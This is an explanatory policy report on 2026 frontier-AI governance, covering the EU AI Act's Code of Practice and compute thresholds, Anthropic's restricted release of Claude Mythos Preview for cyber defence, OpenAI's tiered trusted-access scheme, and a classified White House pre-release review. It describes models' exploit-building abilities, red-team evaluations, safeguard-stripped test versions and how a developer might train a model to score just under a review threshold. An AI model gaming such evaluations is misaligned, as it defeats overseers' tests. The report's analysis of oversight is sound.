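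Most of the leading American developers signed the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that accepted the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Europe's Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers, are not on the list. Companies can still join because there is no deadline, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. In July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety work matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

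Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. In a post on X, the company argued that other parts of the Act and the Code would hurt innovation, and that the copyright provisions overreached.

Meta refused to sign the Code (PPC Land). Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) names Meta's Llama among the models advanced enough for the Code's safety chapter, and Article 55 of the Act applies to such models whether or not their developer signs. In August 2026 Meta accepted a different European code, on labelling AI-generated content, according to *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026).

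### A worked example

Suppose a Californian developer plans a model with 500 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the weights, and tokens are the word fragments into which a developer splits text. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, roughly two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is

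6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations.

A model built in California with 6 × 10^25 training operations would exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 but fall short of the state's frontier-model threshold of 10^26. It would count as a frontier model in California only if later training added another 4 × 10^25 operations.

In many large models, each token uses only some of the parameters, called the active parameters. The formula in the Commission's guidelines is written for dense models, in which every parameter handles every token, and it uses the total number of parameters. If the example model had 2 trillion parameters in total, the formula would give 2.4 × 10^26, four times the computation performed. Providers may choose another method if they believe it is accurate to within 30%, so they may count only active parameters. A 30% error would still leave the estimate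 for the example model at 4.2 × 10^25 or more, clearly above the European threshold.

At the chip speed and utilisation the Commission assumes in one of its examples, the training run would occupy 20,000 chips for about 70 days and pass 10^25 operations on day 12. But the developer knows the total before training starts, so its two weeks to notify the Commission begin at the planning stage.

Article 52 of the AI Act puts the duty to notify the Commission on the "provider", and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. The Commission also expects notification from a company that has not yet done so but is training a model with a view to placing it on the EU market. A developer that has not decided whether to sell in Europe could argue that it has nothing to notify.

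#### Internal use

For the first three months, only the developer's own engineers use the finished model. If they use it for experiments, no further duties apply. It is less clear whether duties apply if they use it to write and repair the software behind a chatbot that the company sells in Paris, because that depends on whether the model is "essential" for providing the chatbot. The guidelines do not explain whether the service would have to fail without the model, or whether it is enough that the work would take much longer. If the personnel department uses the model to rank applicants for a job in Dublin, it affects the rights of people in the Union, and on the Commission's reading the full set of duties applies even though no outside customer has used the model. On the narrower reading of the Act, which requires the model to be supplied, the duties still do not apply.

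If the provider later released the model in Europe, it would have to take account of what had happened inside the company before the release. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the main training run, and Article 55 covers risks from development as well as from use. Officials would still learn of these events late.

#### Access for 50 firms

Next the developer offers the model to 50 chosen firms, three of them in the EU. The Act sets no minimum number of customers, and the Commission's example of copying a model onto one customer's machines suggests that a single commercial supply is enough. If the three firms use the model for their ordinary business in Europe, the developer has placed it on the market, even if it charges nothing. Before giving them access, the developer needs an authorised representative, the documentation and a risk assessment. It also has to publish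 the training-data summary, even though the public cannot use the model. If it signed the Code, its Model Report is due as well.

The developer might reply that the three firms are testers, which raises the dispute over the research exclusion. It might instead reply that the firms are registered in Europe but use the model only in their American offices, under American contracts. In that case, it is hard to identify a supply on the Union market, and neither the Act nor the guidelines settle the question.

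Even if the developer leaves out the three European firms, it could still become a provider through one of the other 47. Under the guidelines, the model counts as placed on the EU market when an American software company builds it into a product and sells that product in Europe.

#### A release in the United States only

A developer that opens a model to the American public and has never supplied it to Europe has no duties as a provider if it excludes the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", as the guidelines require. The exclusion has to cover the model's use in other companies' products. Simply avoiding advertising in Europe would not be enough.

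Under such an exclusion, a software company that ignores it and sells a product containing the model in Europe becomes the model's provider. This protects the developer but works badly as regulation, because the software company would have to give the Commission an evaluation of a model whose weights and training data it may never have seen.

#### General release

If the developer offers the model worldwide, the duties described above all apply, and the uncertainties about supply disappear. The Act excuses providers of openly licensed models from much of the documentation and from appointing a representative, but not if the model has systemic risk. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta had not yet announced whether it would release the weights of its model Muse Wonder, and linked that choice to how the company would file in Europe.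 If the model is above the threshold, releasing its weights would not exempt Meta from these duties.

The European Commission treats someone who modifies the published weights as a new provider only if the change is significant. As a rule of thumb, that means further training that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. In the example this would take over 2 × 10^25 operations, far beyond most companies' means. When the original developer trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, so the developer updates its documents and continues its risk assessment.

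### Market access and products withheld from Europe

Companies that want to sell in Europe often follow EU rules worldwide because one standard costs them less than two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". If it holds for frontier models, European law could influence releases outside the EU, where it has no authority.

Some of the Act's duties could plausibly affect models outside Europe too. A developer usually trains one model for all its markets, so it cannot protect the weights for European customers while leaving them exposed elsewhere. If it tests the model for help with biological weapons, the results apply in every market. The signatures on the Code are some evidence of this wider effect, but they are weaker evidence because the companies had already promised the White House in 2023 that they would red-team their models and protect unreleased weights.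 Still, CSET judged that the safety chapter goes far beyond industry practice, which suggests that signatories took on additional work.

A company can easily decide country by country where to release a model. A developer that hosts its model can refuse European accounts, and one that publishes weights can exclude Europeans in the licence. American companies had done both before the Act's duties for models took effect.

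In May 2023 Google opened its chatbot Bard to about 180 countries and territories, but not the EU. The Irish data protection regulator had asked for more information about how Bard handled personal data. Google launched Bard in the EU in July, after giving users more information and more control.

Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from European customers. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest technology platforms. European iPhone owners received the features at the end of March 2025, about five months after Americans.

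In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. When it published Llama 3.2 that September, it withheld the licence for the multimodal versions from people living in the EU and companies based there. But in July Meta had released the text-only Llama 3.1 in Europe, even though the largest version had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well above the AI Act's threshold for systemic-risk duties. The prospect of those duties therefore does not explain why Meta withheld only the multimodal models. Meta's open dispute with European regulators at the time was over whether data protection law allowed it to train AI on its users' posts.

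These cases are imperfect evidence about the AI Act because its duties for models had not begun to apply. The companies' explanations also served their interests, since Apple and Meta were campaigning against European rules. EU law affected when Europeans got the products and, in Bard's case, how the product treated its users. It did not delay the products elsewhere, and Google, Apple and Meta went ahead with their American releases while they argued with European officials. The cases do not support the strong version of the Brussels effect, in which Europe's conditions determine whether a model is released at all. A weaker version, in which those conditions shape how developers test, document and protect models they intend to sell everywhere, is plausible.

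A developer that excludes Europe may also lose American customers. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 let Europeans use products that other companies had built with the multimodal models. Under the Commission's later guidelines, an exclusion with that exception would probably not have been clear enough to keep Meta from being the provider. To avoid the Act's duties on models, a developer has to forbid its American customers to build the model into anything they sell in Europe. A software company with European users may then choose another developer's model for all its products.

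## Anthropic chooses who may use Mythos Preview, April and May 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available anywhere. The model was unusually good at breaking into software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the company's plan to give chosen organisations access instead, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a model as good.

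Anthropic did not claim that any rule required it to restrict access. A footnote in its *System Card* (2026) states that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic's overall conclusion under that policy was that catastrophic risks remained low. The company therefore restricted access on its own judgement and could relax the restriction when it chose.

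Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Before allowing widespread internal use, the company held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage its internal systems. The company had never done this for an earlier model.

### What the model could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way of using it. Earlier models found many vulnerabilities but could seldom turn them into exploits. Mythos Preview could do both, and could combine several exploits into a complete attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives these abilities as one of Anthropic's main reasons for the restricted release.

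Anthropic measured the change on flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, had already fixed. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced one 181 times (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*). The test was easier than attacking a real browser because it left out some of Firefox's defences. Nearly every success also relied on the same two flaws, but when Anthropic removed them, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

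The model also needed little expert help. Carlini and colleagues describe engineers with no security training who asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to find or exploit flaws. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other developers could expect their models to acquire it too.

Over several weeks, Anthropic used the model to find thousands of serious software flaws that developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Security contractors checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

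Outsiders could not check much of this in April because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, and publishing them would have helped attackers. For some findings, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document describing the finding. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recompute its hash and confirm that the company had the finding in April.

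*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports independent tests of the model. The institute built a simulated company network that took 32 steps to capture, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview captured the whole network in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had done so. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

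Epoch AI, a research group, later compared results from about fifteen hacking benchmarks and also found a major advance in building exploits.

### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic named eleven launch partners, all based in the United States. Nine were technology companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, and the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026) notes that JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic had confirmed, although Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley reportedly had access.

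On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organisations, which were poorly represented in the first group. Many supply software that other organisations and governments depend on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on a single partner could, in most cases, affect more than 100 million people, which is the closest it came to publishing a selection criterion.

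In *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, Constantin (2026) put the total at roughly 200 organisations in mid-June, including the US government. That fits Anthropic's figures, but fewer may have been using the model, because each new organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

Participants could use the model only for defensive security work. Anthropic asked them to share what they learned with one another as far as they could. Anthropic covered up to $100 million of use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

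Anthropic monitored participants' use but did not automatically block any of it. It looked for activity with almost no innocent purpose, such as writing a computer worm, and for work that could help either attackers or defenders, such as building exploits or searching for security flaws. Anthropic planned to block the first kind, and much of the exploit-building, in models it sold to everyone, so the chosen organisations received both earlier access and fewer restrictions.

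In its April and June announcements, Anthropic did not name most of the participants or their countries. It also did not describe the security requirements or the contracts, or say which applicants it had turned down. Defense One (2026) called the model's distribution "a non-public process".

Computerworld cited a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group had been using Mythos regularly, though not for hacking. Bloomberg based its report on an unnamed source and screenshots.

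### Requests from those left out

Only some US government agencies had the model. The National Security Agency and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks, power plants and other essential services, did not, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's risks and benefits, as Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported at the time of the announcement, but the briefing did not let CISA scan anything with the model. CISA was not close to getting access until around the start of June.

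The White House wanted more federal agencies to use the model, even though the government was also trying to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the Pentagon. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) described the talks over access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House on 17 April, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

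In late April Anthropic proposed adding about 70 companies to the list, for a total of roughly 120. White House officials objected on security grounds and because they doubted that the company had enough computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* attributed the doubts about computing power to the presidential adviser David Sacks and other officials. Anthropic replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was still discussing further participants with the government.

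News outlets differed on how much force this objection had. The Next Web wrote that the White House "opposes" the plan, while The Decoder wrote that it had "rejected" it. Officials may have delayed the expansion, but Anthropic did expand the programme five weeks later, by twice as many organisations, after what it called close collaboration with the US government and others.

In Europe, financial supervisors objected first. On 21 April Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, called for all relevant institutions to have access to Mythos Preview "to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). His argument was partly commercial, since a bank that can repair its systems earlier has an advantage over its competitors.

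In an interview reported by Becker (2026) on 29 April, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, urged the European Commission and European governments to make an official request to Anthropic or the United States. He said German banks understood the threat, but without the model they could not test which of their weaknesses it would find. Sources had told Reuters that Anthropic planned to give European banks access soon.

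Two weeks later they still did not have access. Frank Elderson, who helps lead banking supervision at the European Central Bank (ECB), confirmed this in the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026) and told banks that it was "not an excuse for inaction". He wanted them to search their systems for flaws with the AI tools they already had and fix even minor ones at once, because the new model could combine these into a serious attack. Startmag's *Why European banks fear Claude Mythos from Anthropic* reported that Japan had meanwhile gained access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was also negotiating for access, and the talks continued into the summer.

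Much of the internet depends on open-source programs that a few people maintain, often unpaid. By 22 May Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects and was sending their maintainers reports of flaws. Several maintainers replied that they were overloaded, and some asked the company to slow down, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's first update on the results. They were already receiving many poor reports that other people had generated with AI. Anthropic had given $4 million to open-source security organisations, compared with the $100 million of model use it had offered the participants.

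### OpenAI checks identities instead

OpenAI faced the same problem but restricted access less. In February it had started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for security workers. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, it opened the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The most trusted could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its current model that refused fewer security requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the company did not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which looks like a criticism of Anthropic. OpenAI preferred to publish criteria, check identities and automate decisions about access over time.

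In late April OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.5, to the public. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access:

- Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Asked to build an exploit for a known flaw, it would refuse and offer safer help.
- Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals. It would build the exploit for testing in their own environment, but would not run it against a live system.
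- A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would test an exploit on a live target. These users had to accept stricter identity checks and monitoring.

GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5. OpenAI was restricting access to a version with safeguards removed, whereas Anthropic was restricting access to the model itself. This difference matters because GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

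OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether safeguards could make such a model safe to sell. In April, OpenAI judged that its current safeguards reduced the risk enough for a broad release, and it expected them to be adequate for its next models. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Constantin noted that by mid-June Anthropic had nevertheless released a less powerful version of Mythos more widely.

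OpenAI still wrote the criteria and chose who could preview the most permissive version. But a small security firm could at least apply and know roughly what it had to prove.

### The head start and who benefited from it

Anthropic's case for restricting access compares language models to fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of random inputs. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security experts had feared, but defenders now rely on them. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders eventually too. Until then, attackers could use a new model to exploit flaws that nobody has yet repaired. Giving defenders the model first would let them repair some of those flaws in time. The commentator thezvi defended the decision on similar grounds in *Claude Mythos*, arguing that selling the model openly would have given attackers ways into nearly all the world's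 software.

Under this argument, people can benefit from the model without having access to it. If Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer, including a German bank that has never used Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Anthropic's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May.

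Repairs came much more slowly. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical in severity. Security firms and Anthropic's staff had checked 1,752 of them and found that about nine in ten were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. The company said that maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw and that it might have missed some repairs, but it acknowledged that the industry could not keep up. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a broader count of 1,596 flaws disclosed and 97 fixed.

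Defenders' head start was also short by one measure, since GPT-5.5 reached the public about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.5 had safeguards to keep attackers from using its hacking skills, so how much time defenders had depends on how hard those safeguards were to jailbreak. In June, Anthropic still expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly with no safeguards.

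Being on Anthropic's list mattered more for a bank's own systems, which updates to shared software don't fix. The largest American banks each used the model to find between several hundred and several thousand weaknesses, most of low to moderate severity, according to Quartz (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reported that they rushed to fix these weaknesses and passed warnings to smaller banks without access. US regulators paused their cybersecurity examinations so that banks could concentrate on repairs, according to The Next Web's *US regulators pause bank cyber exams*. Smaller American banks therefore got some benefit from the larger banks' access. Elderson could offer European banks only weaker help, advising them to watch what banks with access were treating as urgent.

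Repairs can make excluded organisations less safe for a while. Elderson warned that Mythos could use a published repair to work out within hours how to attack the original flaw. If attackers obtained a similar model, they could use each repair by a Glasswing partner to find weaknesses in the systems of anyone slow to install it.

Neither Elderson nor Theurer cited an attack that access would have prevented, so they had good reason to worry about the risk from exclusion but could not show that it had caused a loss. The objection to how organisations were selected does not depend on such an attack. Choosing organisations whose failure would affect 100 million people is sensible if the aim is to protect the most people quickly, but it leaves a regional hospital or a small country's bank among the last to get access, and those institutions had no say in the criterion.

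Anthropic accepted part of this. In April it wrote that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might be ideal for such work in the medium term. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools. In October 2026 it moved Glasswing's members into an expanded programme with three levels of access, which security teams could apply to join.

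## The White House sets up voluntary review before release, May to August 2026

When Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview in April 2026, the US government's one established way to examine such a model before release was through voluntary agreements between developers and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Between May and August, the White House added a second system, which relies on security agencies and classified tests and gives the government a part in choosing a model's first users. Developers may decline to take part, and the White House has not published the detailed rules.

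### New testing agreements and a cancelled signing

On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after public release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. A developer may hand over a version with some or all of its safeguards removed, which helps testers find out whether a model can write an exploit that it would otherwise refuse to write. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the new administration's priorities. CAISI now had agreements with five leading developers.

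The White House was already considering a larger step, an executive order on vetting all new models before they reached the market, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first, without the power to block them. CAISI's announcement interfered with these plans. A person familiar with the matter said CAISI had to take it down shortly after posting it, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

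By 20 May, a draft order asked developers to submit their models voluntarily at least 90 days before public launch, and to let some operators of critical infrastructure use them too, according to Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026). The White House called off the signing on 21 May, though some trackers wrongly record an order as signed that day. Tech Jack Solutions dates the withdrawal correctly but describes the 90-day review as mandatory, which conflicts with the "voluntary framework" that Axios found in the draft.

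President Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Tom's Hardware noted that it cut the 90 days to 30. Axios later attributed the delay in signing to infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the programme should be.

### How review works under Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified test and a voluntary framework for using it. The White House text sets out a procedure with four steps:

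1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They consult the National Cyber Director, who heads the White House's cybersecurity office, as well as the president's science adviser and, through NIST, the Commerce Department.
2. The director of the NSA determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the director of CISA. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold.
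3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select these trusted partners, which receive the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

The order lets the NSA director choose the threshold but is less clear about who applies it to a particular model. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interprets the order as giving the NSA that job too. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that the decision therefore belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

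The NSA is a reasonable judge of hacking ability, since breaking into foreign computer networks is part of its work. It could also have its own uses for a model that finds unknown flaws in software. The order subjects government access to requirements on use, confidentiality and insider risk, but leaves the details to the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the NSA may use a model under review for its own operations.

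Section 3 is also narrower than earlier federal testing, which covered biological weapons as well as hacking. Under Executive Order 14409, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test it by agreement with the developer, though the new order gives CAISI no role.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners and sets no length for the partner stage. A developer that gave officials a model on 1 September could therefore give it to its partners on 1 October and to the public some weeks later. News reports usually describe the 30 days as a period before public release. According to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the White House's fact sheet also does so, with the government and the trusted partners sharing the period.

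Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. But this clause limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export controls, which the Commerce Department used against two Anthropic models on 12 June. Section 5 also creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer could not rely on the order in court if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days.

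Section 2 of the order responds to complaints from those Anthropic had left out. It requires CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". It also requires the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate how software flaws are found and fixes are distributed. The clearinghouse could help the volunteer maintainers who had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

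### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request

The first release to follow this pattern came in late June, more than a month before the framework was ready. The administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

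OpenAI confirmed the request in a statement on its website, writing that "at their request" it was starting with a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. It called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models (The National, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), GPT-5.6 was the second case in a month in which concerns about capabilities had kept a leading developer's best model from general release.

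OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited preview began. The government's request clearly affected the release. In April, OpenAI had expected its safeguards to be adequate for its next models, but in June it restricted GPT-5.6 and said it did so because the government had asked. It is much less clear whether the review made the model safer. Axios' source said the administration wanted to be sure of the safeguards, but neither the source nor OpenAI, in its statement, mentioned a fault that government testers had found or a safeguard that OpenAI had changed as a result.

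### The framework of 1 August

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been finished by the deadline but would not say what it contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and submitted edits in late July.

The next day the National Cyber Director's office went through the document with company staff at the White House. Attendees included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies (Forlini, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026), as well as Google (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026). Three people familiar with the discussions said the administration had no plans to publish the framework (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI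 framework under wraps*, 2026). It was unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners.

The public knows about the framework's contents through people who attended or heard about these meetings. They told Axios, in *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework did not clearly define the last two conditions. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, describes a somewhat narrower version that specifies state-of-the-art capabilities in cybersecurity and hacking. The sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google most, and thought that Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to submit their models.

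During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of everyone who used them. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models", without saying whose employees. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) took this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal use, which US rules otherwise leave almost entirely to the developer. The limit more likely applies to government employees, because the order requires protection against insiders as a condition of the government's access.

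Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version. Tests of an early version might miss abilities that later training adds. But testing a nearly finished model leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the testers find, and the developer may not want to delay the launch.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick share the lead on the review.

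#### Open-weight models

The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models and includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models once they have been released. The exemption is odd because review before release matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall afterwards.

The administration had reasons to exempt open-weight models. Ramkumar described the exemption as part of an effort to make AI safe without slowing innovation, and American open-weight developers such as Nvidia compete with cheap Chinese models. A voluntary American scheme would also have little influence over Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, whose open-weight releases worry Washington most, according to Nolan. American open-weight models would still be hard to withdraw if they turned out to be dangerous. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they might add open models later, according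 to Mitchell.

### Secrecy

People from both parties criticised the decision not to publish the framework, as did people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told Mitchell that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, compared the framework to a rulebook that only the players had read. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

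In the administration's first reply, the White House official told Axios that the government would not "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. Others defended keeping the document secret for national security reasons and because it was still changing.

Chilson's distinction is a good one. If the benchmark were public, a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold, and an attacker could learn which methods the government considers most dangerous. Publishing the length of the review, the names of the agencies and the rules for handling a model would be far less risky. Five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, sent a letter asking how the government would classify models as national security risks, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal, according to Campus Technology's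 *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing, without any legal authority, which companies may release their products and which customers get access. As a description of the order, the claim about release is overstated, because the order lets a developer release its model whatever the testers think. Officials also need little legal authority to ask a developer to take part, though they would need it to compel one.

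The government answered on 30 October by withholding everything. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and disclosed only an index describing them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index:

- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
- A draft executive order dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing, includes legal discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government cites it as the record covering the framework's legal authority.
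- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

The government refused to release the information despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. To withhold the framework, it partly relied on an exemption that covers only properly classified information, and warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the official's August remark implying that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed in early November.

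### The advantage to large developers

Three companies edited the draft, and about a dozen heard a preview of the result. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this favours the large developers that have read the rules, and noted that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Smaller companies told Nolan they feared customers would come to prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

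The White House official replied that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The framework also places most of its burden on those three. A company with a less capable model can release it without waiting, and Nolan reported that some observers expected the exemptions to help companies trying to catch up. Whether the large developers gain overall depends on how much customers value an official review, and there was little evidence on this by August.

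A company whose next model might cross the threshold has a stronger complaint, because it has to plan a launch without knowing whether officials will consider the model state of the art. The order provides for sharing the classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials decide whether to share them.

The index also shows that the government's trusted partners were "derived from confidential customer lists" that companies had submitted. An organisation that is neither a customer of a leading developer nor about to become one may therefore have no way onto the list. Anthropic's critics had objected that a company alone decided who could defend themselves first. Under the new system, companies still appear to propose the names, and the government clears them.

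### Delay and pressure

The delays so far have been modest. GPT-5.6 reached the public about two weeks after its limited preview began. The 90-day review in the May draft would have been a much greater burden, lasting longer than the interval between OpenAI's releases of GPT-5.5 in late April and GPT-5.6 on 9 July. The senators were more concerned about the review's unpredictability than its length. They argued that this unpredictability could push businesses and governments towards Chinese models.

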